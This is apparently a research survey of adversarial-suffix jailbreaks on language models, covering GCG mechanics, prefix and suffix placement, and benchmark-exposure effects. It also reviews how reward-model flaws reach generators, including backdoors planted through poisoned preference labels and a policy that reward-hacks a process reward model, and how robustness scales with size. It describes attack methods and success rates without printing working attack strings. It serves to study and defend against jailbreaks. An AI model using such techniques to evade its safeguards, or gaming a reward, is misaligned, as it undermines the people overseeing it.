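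| Copy the attention outputs at the markers from a successful attack into a failed one on the same request | Most of the failed attacks now succeed |
| Reward attention from the suffix to the markers during the search | Average universality rises |
| Shrink the largest 1% of contributions from the user's text to the markers to a tenth of their size | Attack success falls from 60% to between 9% and 24% |

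Blocking attention when the reply already opens with agreement shows that the suffix does more than supply an agreeing first word. The suffix evidently also makes the model less likely to switch to a refusal later in the reply.

Blocking and copying show that the attack works mainly through the template markers. They do not show that the size of the suffix's contribution matters, because they remove or replace everything that attention carries from the suffix to those positions. The change to the search objective tests the effect of size more directly. It raised average universality from 11.2% to 20.9% on Gemma2-2B and from 2.1% to 9.5% on Llama 3.1 8B, without extra computation. The increase on Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 35.1% to 38.6%, is small enough to be chance.

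Shrinking the largest contributions also tests whether their size matters. It did little damage to the models' ordinary abilities, lowering scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, by at most one point. The starting rate was 60% because the test set was designed so that 60% of its prompts were known successes. All the suffixes came from searches on the unmodified models. A new search against the modified model might find suffixes that still work, as with the "purple" defences of Kim and colleagues, so the experiment is better evidence for the explanation than for the defence.

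### What a suffix-only test misses

The explanation may not extend to adversarial tokens placed before the request. Eddoubi and colleagues optimised GCG tokens as prefixes and as suffixes, and measured the attention from the tokens of the target opening to each part of the prompt. In successful suffix attacks, the adversarial tokens received more of this attention in later layers. In successful prefix attacks, most of it went to the request at most layers.

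A jailbreak therefore does not always require high attention to the adversarial tokens. However, the two studies measured different things. Ben-Tov and colleagues measured contributions to the last template marker, where a prefix could still dominate even if the opening's tokens attend mainly to the request. Computing the dominance score for successful prefixes would show whether it does.

Prefixes can also reveal weaknesses that a suffix search misses. On Qwen2.5-7B, the prefix search's success rate was 15 points higher, so a suffix-only test would have made the model look considerably safer than it was. Running both searches would find still more successes if they worked on different requests. Eddoubi and colleagues do not report the overlap, but when they tried the finished tokens at both ends of the prompt, the prefix search succeeded on 36% of requests to Llama 2 and the suffix search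 on 41%, so together the two must have succeeded on between 41% and 77%.

Some of that gain could come from searching twice. A second suffix search from a different random start might also succeed on new requests, and the study has no such control. The Qwen result does not have this problem because it compares one prefix search with one suffix search.

### Coding requests and general safety requests

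The choice of requests can affect attack success as much as the position of the tokens. With GPT-4o as the judge, Tan and colleagues' attacks succeeded more often on harmful coding requests than on AdvBench for Llama-3.2-1B and GPT-OSS-20B. The gaps of 23 and 8 points exceed the standard deviations of about 2 to 4 points, so random variation between runs probably does not explain them. On Qwen2.5-0.5B the difference was small enough to be noise, so the study's claim that coding requests are more vulnerable at every model size is too strong.

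Tan and colleagues suggest that a model assesses whether a reply would be harmful, and that this is harder for code than for ordinary language. A program that deletes records, for example, may be routine maintenance or an attempt to hide a break-in. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, and the coding requests may differ from those in AdvBench in severity or wording as well as in subject.

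The small models may also have complied with more of the coding requests before any attack. Tan and colleagues report a near-zero success rate without a suffix for GPT-OSS-20B, but no such baseline for the other two models. A stronger test would pair requests for the same harmful outcome, one asking for code and the other for an explanation, and compare the results for each with and without a suffix.

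### From early baselines to newer models

JailbreakBench gave researchers a common baseline in 2024. GCG needs a model's weights, so Robey could report direct GCG results on JailbreakBench requests only for Vicuna and Llama 2. Success depends heavily on the target model. In later tests on the 7B versions of these two models, the suffixes of Eddoubi and colleagues succeeded on 91% of AdvBench requests to Vicuna and 40% to Llama 2. This version of Vicuna is a fine-tuned Llama 2, so the gap probably comes from later stages of training rather than the architecture. Across the five similarly sized models in that study, success rates ranged from 11% on DeepSeek to 94% on Mistral.

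*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a "systematization of knowledge", gives the broadest comparison for newer models. It tests 13 jailbreak attacks on ten models released between 2023 and 2025. The attacks do not include GCG, and most of them reword or disguise a request or spread it over several turns, so the results concern jailbreaks in general more than optimised suffixes.

Xu and colleagues used the 200 HarmBench requests and a new set that overlaps little with them. The table shows each model's average success rate over the 13 attacks.

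| Model | HarmBench | New requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 59% | 46% |
| Llama 3 8B | 42% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57% | 52% |
| Mistral 7B | 62% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 35% | 43% |
| o1-mini | 17% | 26% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 23% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24% | not reported |
| Qwen3-235B | 62% | 61% |

The first four are the study's older models. Several newer ones resist attacks much better, but DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B are as easy to attack as Mistral 7B. Even the best models are vulnerable to some attacks. ReNeLLM, which rewrites a request and hides it inside a harmless-looking task, succeeded on 69% of HarmBench requests to o1-mini and 80% of those to Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

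### Whether exposure to the benchmark explains the fall

HarmBench came out in early 2024, so developers of later models could have trained on its requests. A model might then refuse those requests without being more robust in general. To examine this, Xu and colleagues compared two older models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral 7B, with two newer ones, o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They also fine-tuned the older models on HarmBench to see whether this would reproduce the newer models' results.

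| Requests | Older pair | Older pair after training on HarmBench | Newer pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 60.0% | 32.1% | 19.8% |
| New requests | 58.7% | 32.6% | 22.8% |

The attack success rate against the newer pair is 40.2 points lower on HarmBench and 36.0 points lower on the new requests. If memorised requests explained the difference, most of it should have disappeared on the new set. Xu and colleagues conclude that the gains come mainly from better data, alignment training and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model before its release.

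The fine-tuning results weaken that conclusion. Training on HarmBench alone closed about 70% of the gap, and it helped almost as much on the new requests. Exposure to a benchmark can evidently teach a model to refuse more widely, so exposure could still explain a good result on new requests. Such a result suggests, though, that the robustness is useful beyond the benchmark.

The size of the fall also depends heavily on which models are compared. Of all ten models, the newer pair had the two lowest attack success rates on HarmBench. Between all four older models and the five newer ones tested on both sets, the gap is 15 points on HarmBench and only 6 on the new requests. The contrast is sharpest for Qwen2.5-Max. LLM-Adaptive, an attack that combines a prompt template with a search over tokens, never succeeded against it on HarmBench but succeeded on 74% of the new requests. The model may have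 learned to refuse HarmBench requests in particular, though a difference in how the attack ran could also explain the result.

The published results for the fine-tuned Mistral on HarmBench and the fine-tuned Qwen on the new requests are identical for all 13 attacks, which looks like a copying error. Xu and colleagues also describe Qwen2.5-7B as older than HarmBench, but it came out in September 2024, the same month as o1-mini. The test gives reasonable evidence that o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet resist these attacks better than the older pair on unfamiliar requests, but it does not show how much of the wider trend comes from benchmark exposure.

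### A robust model or a failed search

A low success rate may mean that few working suffixes exist or that the search did not find them. Tan and colleagues take the 4.0% rate on GPT-OSS-20B as a sign of greater robustness. However, they suggest the rate is low because a larger model's loss is harder to optimise, which would be a failure of the search. Their search budget was also small, so the result does not show which explanation is correct.

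The clearest evidence that a search has failed is a working suffix it missed, and Eddoubi and colleagues' results include such evidence for DeepSeek. GCG suffixes optimised on DeepSeek itself succeeded on 12% of requests when tried at both ends of the prompt, while suffixes optimised on Qwen2.5 succeeded against DeepSeek on 27% of the same requests. The direct search therefore missed working suffixes for at least 15% of all the requests. A team that ran only that search would have overestimated the model's robustness.

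A better search can also show that an earlier one fell short, even with the same amount of computing. When Ben-Tov and colleagues changed the objective but kept the model and the number of search steps the same, average universality on Llama 3.1 8B more than quadrupled from 2.1%. The original figure was therefore partly a result of the search. Similarly, Geisler and colleagues' new objective doubled GCG's success rate on Llama 3 8B.

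Some suffixes work on many requests, so before recording that an attack failed, a tester can try suffixes that worked on other requests to the same model. This takes little compute. If one of them works, the original search missed a working suffix. If none does, the result is harder to interpret, because all the suffixes may share the same limitations.

Success with a different kind of attack is weaker evidence about suffixes. ReNeLLM's 69% success rate on o1-mini shows that the model is not robust to jailbreaks in general, but not that a working suffix exists, since the model might comply with a disguised request and still resist a gibberish suffix.

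A near-zero success rate can also reflect the attacker's limited access to information. On HarmBench, LLM-Adaptive succeeded on 91% to 99% of requests to the five models with public weights, but on 5% or fewer of requests to four of the five closed models. These closed models may be better defended, or the attack may have lacked signals it relies on, such as token probabilities, which some commercial services do not provide. LLM-Adaptive succeeded on 74% of new requests to Qwen2.5-Max, which is closed, and this suggests that restricted access is not the whole explanation.

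When an attack fails, the search records can help to show why. If the loss for the target opening remains high, the search has not met its own objective, and a larger budget or a different starting point may help. If the model writes the opening and then refuses, the objective is at fault. A tester can check this by supplying the opening and seeing whether the model continues. GPT-OSS-20B's written reasoning adds a difficulty because it gives the model more opportunity to switch to a refusal after a compliant start.

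Evidence of robustness is stronger if attack success stays low with a search budget many times larger and across different objectives, starting points and token positions. The same search should also succeed on a comparable model known to be vulnerable, to show that the method works at that scale. Tan and colleagues' success on Qwen2.5-0.5B shows that their code can find working suffixes, but that model has a fortieth as many parameters as GPT-OSS-20B. Even a thorough search that fails cannot prove that no suffix works. A guarantee requires a different method, such as the deletion defence of Kumar and colleagues, which covers suffixes up to a chosen length, provided the safety filter recognises the original request as harmful.

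## How a reward model's weaknesses reach the generator trained on it

Making a reward model harder to fool might also make the generator trained on it harder to jailbreak with adversarial suffixes, but there is little evidence on this. It would do so if robustness were a single property that the generator inherits from the reward model, an idea that the mathematics of preference training gives some support. In experiments, a reward model's flaws mostly show up in the generator's answers to ordinary prompts.

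### The implicit reward

Xie, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem*, make the case for a link. They start from the usual RLHF objective, with its penalty for drifting from the starting model. Let π(y | x) be the trained generator's probability for response y, π_ref(y | x) the starting model's probability, and β the strength of the penalty. The policy that maximises the objective is:

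π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward:

r(x, y) = β [log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Anyone with both models can therefore calculate the reward that would have produced the trained generator, up to a constant for each prompt. Xie and colleagues call the difference in square brackets the implicit reward. The calculation works for any model fine-tuned from π_ref, whether or not its developers used a reward model.

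Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same identity to put the implicit reward into the pairwise loss, and trains the generator directly on chosen and rejected responses. The implicit reward is the only reward used in this training.

Comparing two responses to the same prompt removes Z(x). The result is a measure that Xie and colleagues call ReGap:

ReGap = [log π(y⁺ | x) − log π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − [log π(y⁻ | x) − log π_ref(y⁻ | x)]

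Here y⁺ is a harmless response, such as a refusal, and y⁻ is a harmful one. A negative ReGap means the implicit reward ranks the harmful response higher, which is the same kind of error as a preference flip on a reward model. On this view, a suffix jailbreaks a generator by changing the prompt to one for which the implicit reward is wrong.

Suppose a generator can answer a harmful request with a specific refusal or a specific harmful reply. The table gives made-up probabilities for both, with the refusal first.

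| Prompt | π_ref | π | Implicit rewards | ReGap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 0.02, 0.10 | 0.80, 0.001 | 3.7, −4.6 | 8.3 |
| Suffix A | 0.01, 0.05 | 0.02, 0.30 | 0.7, 1.8 | −1.1 |
| Suffix B | 0.01, 0.40 | 0.10, 0.20 | 2.3, −0.7 | 3.0 |

Without a suffix, training made the refusal 40 times as likely as before and the harmful reply a hundredth as likely. With suffix A, the harmful reply gained more from training than the refusal did, so ReGap is negative and the attack fits the theory. Suffix B does not fit the theory. After training, the harmful reply is twice as likely as the refusal, but ReGap is positive because that ratio was even higher before training.

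Something like suffix B may occur in practice. Xie and colleagues report that ReGap stayed positive on every attacked prompt for Llama-2-7B-Chat, although 5% of their attacks on that model succeeded at the first attempt. They judged success by checking for refusal phrases, so some of those successes could be false.

### How well ReGap predicts jailbreaks

On Vicuna-13B, ReGap separates successful attacks from failed ones better than the loss on the harmful response does. Given one success and one failure chosen at random, ReGap ranks them correctly 97% of the time, compared with 82% for the loss. Attacks with a negative ReGap nearly always worked, while many with a very low loss failed.

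This makes ReGap a useful search objective but is weak evidence that the vulnerability comes from the reward used in training. One of ReGap's terms is the probability that the generator still gives its usual refusal. Any measure that includes this probability should predict a jailbreak better than the harmful response's loss alone.

Another reason to doubt that the attack depends on recovering the reward from training is that, in one test, it worked equally well with an unrelated reference model. Xie and colleagues used Llama-2-7B as π_ref in their main experiments, even for Vicuna-13B, which was not trained from it. When they attacked Llama-2-7B-Chat with an unrelated model of 1.1 billion parameters as π_ref, the success rate within ten attempts was 10.6%, the same as with Llama-2-7B. With no reference model, it fell to zero. They suggest that the reference model keeps the search from concentrating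 too much on making the refusal unlikely, which an unrelated model may also be able to do.

Xie and colleagues also tested five generators with a planted trigger phrase. ReGap was negative on nearly 99% of prompts that contained the right trigger, about 40% with another generator's trigger and about 20% with none. But they took each harmful response from the generator's own reply to the triggered prompt. The trigger was almost certain to make that response more likely, so the 99% result is weak evidence that ReGap would find an unknown weakness.

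### Where the link breaks

The formula for π describes a policy that is optimal on its training prompts, which are unlikely to include a prompt with an optimised suffix. The generator's behaviour on such a prompt depends on how its training generalised, so its implicit reward can favour a harmful reply that the actual reward model would have scored correctly.

Kim and colleagues created almost exactly this situation in their experiments with the word "purple". They trained one set of generators with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The reward was a fixed rule that no suffix can fool, giving 0 to outputs containing the word and 5 to all others. On ordinary test questions, the generators avoided the word 11% to 15% of the time before training and 91% to 100% of the time afterwards. With GCG suffixes added to the questions, the trained generators and others trained with DPO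 avoided it at most 3.5% of the time.

The reward was perfect, so the failure came from what the generators learned from it. A robust reward model is therefore not enough to make a generator robust. It might still help, but Kim and colleagues did not train a generator on a flawed reward for comparison. They found that a larger set of training questions would not remove the weakness.

A reward model's weakness does not always pass to the generator trained on it. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) tampered with preference labels so that a secret trigger in the prompt would bring out harmful replies. Tampering with 0.5% of the labels was enough to corrupt the reward model, but the generator trained on it with PPO did not acquire the weakness. For the trigger to work on the generator, they had to tamper with a larger share of the labels, which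 they consider probably impractical for an attacker.

The two kinds of attack also change different texts, usually the response for a reward model and the prompt for a generator. The comparison that would connect them is whether the reward model still prefers the refusal when the suffix is on the prompt:

r(x + α, y⁺) > r(x + α, y⁻)

A reward model could pass this test and still give high scores to responses that end in gibberish. Training against altered responses may not improve it either. Of the methods Tamber and colleagues combined, only PGD training alters the prompt as well as the response.

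### What a policy learns from a flawed reward

A reward model's flaws can affect the ordinary answers of a generator trained on it. *Reward Under Attack* describes a test in which Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small generator, was trained on 2024 AIME problems with a process reward model's score as its only reward.

With the 1.5B Skywork model as the reward model, the generator's reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while its accuracy never exceeded 3% to 4%. With the 7B Qwen model, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. *Reward Under Attack* summarises the two runs as rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%, but the reward figure clearly fits only the Qwen run.

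The score rose sharply without a matching gain in correct answers, which is evidence that the reward is flawed. The low accuracy alone proves little, because AIME problems may be too hard for a generator of this size.

To find out what the Skywork policy had learned, the researchers had its solutions to the 2025 problems reworded without changing the mathematics. They then compared average scores:

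| Solutions | Average score |
|---|---|
| Generator before training | 0.246 |
| Generator after training | 0.641 |
| After training, reworded | 0.472 |

Training raised the score by 0.395, and rewording removed 0.169 of that, or 43%. The study attributes this share to style. Rewording ordinary solutions had barely changed the larger Skywork model's scores, so a drop of this size suggests that the policy had found wording that the reward model overrates. The other 57% remained after rewording, but it isn't evidence of better reasoning, since accuracy on the training problems had barely moved. The 43% applies only to the Skywork run. In the Qwen run, the policy had stopped attempting the problems and wrote the same introductory sentence every time.

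That collapse shows that a token attack on a reward model can miss a weakness that training a policy exposes. The Qwen model had resisted the search for adversarial tokens, which had to leave the flawed solution in place. A policy can leave the solution out, and a reply with no mathematical claims has no wrong step to lower the score. The token attack alone would have made the Qwen model look like the safer reward model for training.

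### Training on harder-to-fool reward models

If flaws in the reward model harm the generator, removing some of those flaws should improve it. Tamber and colleagues tested this by training Llama generators of 3 and 8 billion parameters with either an undefended reward model or one that had undergone their combined adversarial training. They used two values of β and rescaled each reward model's scores by the mean and spread of its scores on the starting generator's responses, so that a larger scale alone could not strengthen the reward's effect on the generator.

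Policies trained on the robust reward models tended to drift less per token from the starting model. This may mean that they exploited the reward model's errors less, but a reward model that scored responses almost at random might also produce little drift, so the quality of the answers matters too.

Gemini 3 Flash compared the 8B generators' answers to 1,774 prompts from two benchmarks, with each pair presented in both orders. The table shows how generators trained on the robust reward models did against those trained on the undefended one.

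| Strength of the reward model's adversarial training | β | Wins | Ties | Losses | Average score difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 0.01 | 46.3% | 11.1% | 42.6% | +0.07 |
| Medium | 0.02 | 46.1% | 14.0% | 39.9% | +0.10 |
| High | 0.01 | 46.5% | 11.0% | 42.5% | +0.07 |
| High | 0.02 | 45.8% | 15.3% | 38.9% | +0.10 |

All four differences are statistically significant but small. Excluding ties, policies trained with the robust reward models won between 52% and 54% of comparisons. RLHF with the undefended reward model improved on the starting generator by 0.29 at the lower β and 0.21 at the higher β. Using a robust reward model added a further gain a quarter to a half that size.

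Two details suggest that the gain is real and comes from robustness. The high-strength reward model had a slightly higher loss on held-out preferences than the undefended model, yet the policies trained on it still did better. The gain also does not seem to come simply from staying close to the starting generator. Doubling β, which holds a policy closer, reduced the undefended model's advantage over the starting generator, while the robust models' advantage only fell from 0.34 to 0.32. The main reservation is that the judge is also a language model and may share some of the reward models' preferences for style.

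### A policy trained to find the flaws

Tamber and colleagues chose the alterations for their adversarial training in advance. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, have a policy look for the flaws instead. Their method, Adv-RM, uses two reward models, the target R₁ and a second model R₂, with both sets of scores rescaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Reinforcement learning then trains a policy to maximise:

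R₁(x, y) − λR₂(x, y), provided that R₁(x, y) > T(x)

T(x) is the target's average score for the starting generator's responses to the same prompt. A response that scores below this threshold always earns less than one that scores above it. With λ at 10, a response that scores 1 on the target and −2 on the second model earns 21, while a response that scores 3 and 2 earns −17. The search therefore favours text that scores well on the target and very low on the second model.

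The extra weight on the second model matters because two reward models can also disagree about a good response. In a test where a larger reward model replaced human judgement, the attack succeeded on 93% of training prompts with the extra weight and 16% without it. The method still cannot detect an error that both reward models make.

Bukharin and colleagues attacked three highly ranked reward models, of 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. Human annotators judged the high-scoring response to be the worse one in 100%, 83% and 79% of pairs, respectively. The 27B model gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt, the 70B model to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the 340B model to text without punctuation.

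Bukharin and colleagues also ran normal RLHF for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. They counted a response as a successful attack only if it scored above average on the target reward model and very poorly on the stand-in for human judgement. Only about 1% of the test responses met this criterion, compared with 100% for Adv-RM when counting the best of four attempts per prompt. Many of the overtrained policy's responses were still good, with minor faults such as too much formatting. A reward model can therefore have severe flaws that normal training rarely exploits, at least with general requests and a moderate number of steps.

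To repair the flaws, Bukharin and colleagues paired each adversarial response with an ordinary response from the starting generator and labeled the adversarial one as rejected. They added about 1,000 such pairs to the preference data and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Adding many more pairs made the final policy worse, possibly because the adversarial responses were too similar to one another.

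In RLHF, policies trained on the repaired reward models kept improving on the starting generator for two to three times as many steps as policies trained on ordinary ones, but their best performance was only slightly higher. A developer who already knows when to stop training would therefore gain little in quality. The main benefit is a wider margin for error in choosing when to stop, which requires about three times the compute of normal RLHF (672 GPU hours against 224).

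Related work also finds that the reward model's robustness improves much more than the generator's quality. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) use the reward model to steer a generator towards responses that the reward model misjudges, then fine-tune the reward model on those responses. They report average robustness gains of 35% to 45%, with the quality of the generator's output preserved under best-of-n selection, PPO and DPO.

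A more robust reward model can also help without changing the generator's weights. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) train one model to insert errors into correct reasoning steps and a process reward model to detect them. Other generators that used this reward model to choose their steps solved 3.4 percentage points more problems on average than they did with the strongest existing process reward model.

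### The missing test

None of these studies trains generators on reward models of varying robustness and then searches for adversarial suffixes that work against those generators. They measure drift, answer quality or accuracy on ordinary prompts, and a generator can improve on all three while remaining just as easy to jailbreak.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) compares two generators under attack, using human annotators to label their replies to the same jailbreak prompts. The generator trained with the study's own method, CS-RLHF, kept refusing, while the one trained with an earlier method, Safe-RLHF, sometimes gave harmful answers. People had engineered the prompts by hand to read naturally, so the result does not concern optimised suffixes. It also cannot be credited to a more robust reward model, because the two methods differ in how they enforce the safety constraint as well as in how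 they score harm.

Tamber and colleagues have released their code and models, so a direct test could build on them. A team could train one copy of a generator with the undefended reward model and another with the robust one, run a new GCG search against each copy, and compare the success rates. The training prompts would need to include harmful requests, since otherwise neither reward model would have much influence on refusals. The copies should also be the same distance from the starting model when attacked, because a copy that has drifted less may keep more of its original refusals regardless of how the reward model would score an attacked prompt.

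The reward model's robustness seems most likely to matter when the generator is trained on prompts that contain adversarial suffixes. The reward model then has to score replies to attacked prompts, and if the suffix misleads it too, training will reinforce the wrong replies. Kim and colleagues avoided this problem when they trained on such prompts, because a check for the word "purple" labelled every reply correctly. New suffix searches still defeated their generators, so even a reward model that no suffix could mislead would remove only one of the reasons such training fails.

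## Robustness and model size

Larger language models outperform smaller ones on most tasks, but earlier research was mixed on whether larger models also resist adversarial attacks better. Larger image classifiers tend to be more robust, and testers generally find larger chat models harder to break, but attacks that fill a long prompt with examples of bad behaviour often work better on larger models. In a much broader test published in 2025, Howe and colleagues found that size alone does not reliably protect a model, although larger models learn more from each example when developers train them to resist attacks.

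### Classifiers from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters

Howe and colleagues compared models within two families, Pythia and Qwen2.5. They fine-tuned each classifier on 20,000 examples per task. Pythia consists of ten research models that share a design and a training set of about 300 billion tokens, and the classifiers made from them have between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters. Qwen2.5 is a newer and more capable family, and they used its models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

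Six of the seven tasks require a choice between two labels. In the other, Qwen2.5-Instruct chat models must refuse harmful requests. The table gives the minimum accuracy before any attack for the smallest and largest model in each family.

| Task | What the model has to do | Pythia | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Recognise spam emails | 98.0%, 99.0% | 99.5%, 99.5% |
| IMDB | Tell whether a film review is positive | 86.1%, 95.5% | 95.0%, 96.5% |
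| Helpful | Pick the more helpful of two conversations | 60.9%, 60.9% | 67.0%, 71.0% |
| Harmless | Pick the less harmful of two conversations | 59.4%, 68.8% | 66.8%, 71.0% |
| PasswordMatch | Tell whether two passwords match | 99.5%, 99.5% | not tested |
| WordLength | Pick the longer of two words | 87.6%, 96.0% | not tested |
| StrongREJECT | Refuse a harmful request | not tested | 55.6%, 98.1% |

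Of the seven tasks, Helpful and Harmless are the closest to reward modelling because their preference data is the kind used to train reward models. But the classifiers for these two tasks take both conversations as a single input and pick one, while a standard reward model scores each response separately.

Howe and colleagues used three attacks, random tokens, GCG and BEAST, and ran a separate search for each text. To keep success rates away from 0% and 100%, they ran GCG for 10 iterations on Spam, IMDB and PasswordMatch, and for 2 on the other three classification tasks. At 128 candidates per iteration, GCG tested 1,280 or 256 candidates per text, far fewer than in most attacks on generators. The random attack made 1,280 attempts.

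### Why size alone is not enough

On IMDB, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia classifier and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On Spam, however, it succeeded more often against the classifier with 6.7 billion parameters than against the one with 124 million. On WordLength, size made no visible difference. Larger Qwen2.5 classifiers were somewhat more robust on IMDB and Harmless, but not on Spam and not clearly on Helpful. The other attacks gave similarly mixed results.

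The reversal on Spam shows why comparing only two or three sizes can mislead. A team that had tested only a 124-million-parameter and a 6.7-billion-parameter model could have concluded that size makes spam filters weaker. Gleave (2024), a co-author of the study, said in *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, a talk on an earlier, Pythia-only version of the experiments, that attack success on Spam fell from about 90% to 10% over the whole range of sizes. Gleave called the improvement inefficient because it took a roughly thousandfold increase in size.

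The results may be mixed partly because ordinary fine-tuning rewards correct labels on ordinary text. On Spam and PasswordMatch, even the smallest model reached nearly perfect accuracy, but the training examples did not determine how it should classify an email followed by ten stray tokens. A larger model may happen to handle such text better, but the training does not require it to.

Size made less difference in Qwen2.5 than in Pythia. The largest Qwen2.5 model is only about 28 times the size of the smallest, compared with about 1,500 times for the Pythia classifiers. Howe and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5's very large training set, much of it generated by larger models, also plays a part.

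The results were much clearer for the chat models. On StrongREJECT, Qwen2.5-Instruct became more robust to GCG with every increase in size. Howe and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which the chat models had received but the classifiers had not. They argue that larger models learn more from the same safety examples.

That explanation is plausible, but the chat models also differ from the classifiers in their task and form of output. Excluding requests that a model answered before the attack should make the smallest model look more robust than it is, but the trend still appeared. However, a small model's refusals may be less stable, so almost any added text would turn some of them into compliance. Adding random suffixes to the same requests would show how often that happens.

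### How success grows with attack compute

Success depended much more regularly on the attacker's compute than on the model's size. Howe and colleagues fitted a straight line for each model:

log₁₀(ρ / (1 − ρ)) = a log₁₀ κ + b

Here ρ is the attack success rate, κ is the compute spent on the attack, and a and b are constants for that model. The fraction ρ / (1 − ρ) is the odds of success, so ten times as much compute multiplies the odds by 10ᵃ. The example below compares two models that an attacker breaks 1% of the time at the starting budget.

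| Attack compute | Success if a = 1 | Success if a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting budget | 1% | 1% |
| 10 times as much | 9% | 3% |
| 100 times as much | 50% | 9% |
| 1,000 times as much | 91% | 24% |

The two models would appear equally robust in a test at the starting budget. The slope a shows how quickly a model's robustness falls as the attacker's budget grows, so a curve is more informative than a single success rate.

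Larger models often had smaller slopes, but there were exceptions. BEAST attacks on Spam scaled better against larger models in both families. With GCG on PasswordMatch and WordLength, the size of the Pythia model hardly affected the slope. For Qwen2.5 on Harmless, the larger models seemed more robust from the curves but less robust from the fitted slopes, and Howe and colleagues warn that such fits can be misleading.

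### Three ways to count the attacker's effort

A study can measure the effort of an attack in GCG iterations, FLOPs, or FLOPs as a share of the compute used to pretrain the model. Suppose a 1-billion-parameter model and a 10-billion-parameter model were both trained on 300 billion tokens, and GCG needs 100 iterations to break the smaller one. The table shows how hard the larger model is to attack relative to the smaller one, depending on how many iterations it withstands.

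| Iterations to break the larger model | Relative effort in iterations | Relative effort in FLOPs | Relative share of pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 200 | 2 | 20 | 2 |

In the first row, the attack breaks the larger model in half as many iterations, but each iteration takes ten times as many FLOPs, so the whole attack takes five times as many. The larger model is therefore more robust when attack effort is measured in FLOPs but less robust when it is measured in iterations.

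In the middle row, the share of pretraining compute agrees with the iteration count because attack compute and pretraining compute are both about ten times higher for the larger model. For a text of 200 tokens with 128 candidates per iteration, 100 iterations take about 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs on the smaller model and 5 × 10¹⁶ on the larger one. Pretraining takes about six FLOPs per parameter per token, or 1.8 × 10²¹ and 1.8 × 10²² FLOPs. The attack therefore uses about 0.0003% of pretraining compute in both cases.

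This agreement depends on both models having trained on the same number of tokens. If the larger model had trained on ten times as many, the last column would read 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, and the larger model would look less robust in every row. Pythia models don't have this problem because their training set has a fixed size. For Qwen2.5, Howe and colleagues had to estimate the number of tokens from an earlier release, and they used 18 trillion for the smallest model and 10.5 trillion for the others. With those estimates, the same number of iterations is a 1.7 times larger share of pretraining compute for the larger models. They therefore look harder to attack than the smallest model even if all of them fail at the same iteration.

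Attacks consistently took more iterations to succeed against larger Pythia models, but about the same number against Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. In both families, attacking a larger model always took more FLOPs. It usually also took a larger share of the model's pretraining compute, though not for every combination of task and attack.

FLOPs are the right unit for estimating what an attacker would pay for compute. Iterations are more useful for testing whether a larger model resists suffixes better, provided each iteration tests the same number of candidates. The share of pretraining compute compares the attack's compute with what the developer used to pretrain the model, but it must be reported with the number of training tokens.

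### Adversarial training needs fewer examples but more compute

Howe and colleagues next trained the classifiers to resist GCG suffixes, using all the Pythia sizes and Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters. In each round they attacked the current model to produce 200 new examples and added these to a pool. They then trained the model on 1,000 texts, up to 800 from the pool and the rest clean. Once the pool had grown, they favoured recent examples and those with a high loss. They also strengthened the attack during training, from 8 to 64 iterations.

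On several tasks, five rounds of training reduced the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Further training reduced it to below 5% for models of every size, and accuracy on clean text usually stayed the same or improved.

Larger models reached a given level of robustness in fewer rounds, and so with fewer examples, but they used more compute in total because each round required more. For instance, a model ten times as large that needed half as many rounds would still use about five times as much compute.

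The training schedule may make larger models appear to learn more from each example than they do. To keep total compute roughly similar, Howe and colleagues trained the largest Pythia model for 5 rounds and the smallest for 60, and increased the attack strength gradually over each run. By round 5, the largest model was training on suffixes from a 64-iteration search, and the smallest on suffixes from about 13 iterations. Both had seen the same number of examples by then, but the larger model's examples were stronger.

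Some of the larger models' apparent efficiency may also come from starting with an advantage. When Howe and colleagues compared each model with its own starting point, large and small models improved at similar rates, so larger models that began ahead kept their lead but did not extend it.

Before adversarial training, an attack using 0.0001% of a Pythia model's pretraining compute succeeded about 50% of the time on Spam. After adversarial training that used 0.001% of pretraining compute, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. The training used ten times as much compute as an attack on one email, but the developer trains the model once, while an attacker who searches separately for each text must repeat the search every time.

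### Which protection carries over to other attacks

Howe and colleagues also tested the trained classifiers against attacks that differed from those in training.

| Training attack | Test attack | How the result depends on size |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, up to 64 iterations | GCG, 128 iterations | All sizes keep their protection and improve at similar rates |
| GCG | BEAST | All sizes gain in proportion to their protection against GCG |
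| Random suffixes | GCG | Smaller models gain more |
| GCG suffixes | GCG tokens 90% of the way through the text | Larger models gain more |
| GCG suffixes | GCG tokens at the front | No size reliably gains |

Howe and colleagues conclude that larger models generally cope better when the attack changes. Only the test that placed the attack tokens 90% of the way through the text clearly supports this. In that test, smaller models improved slowly or stopped improving.

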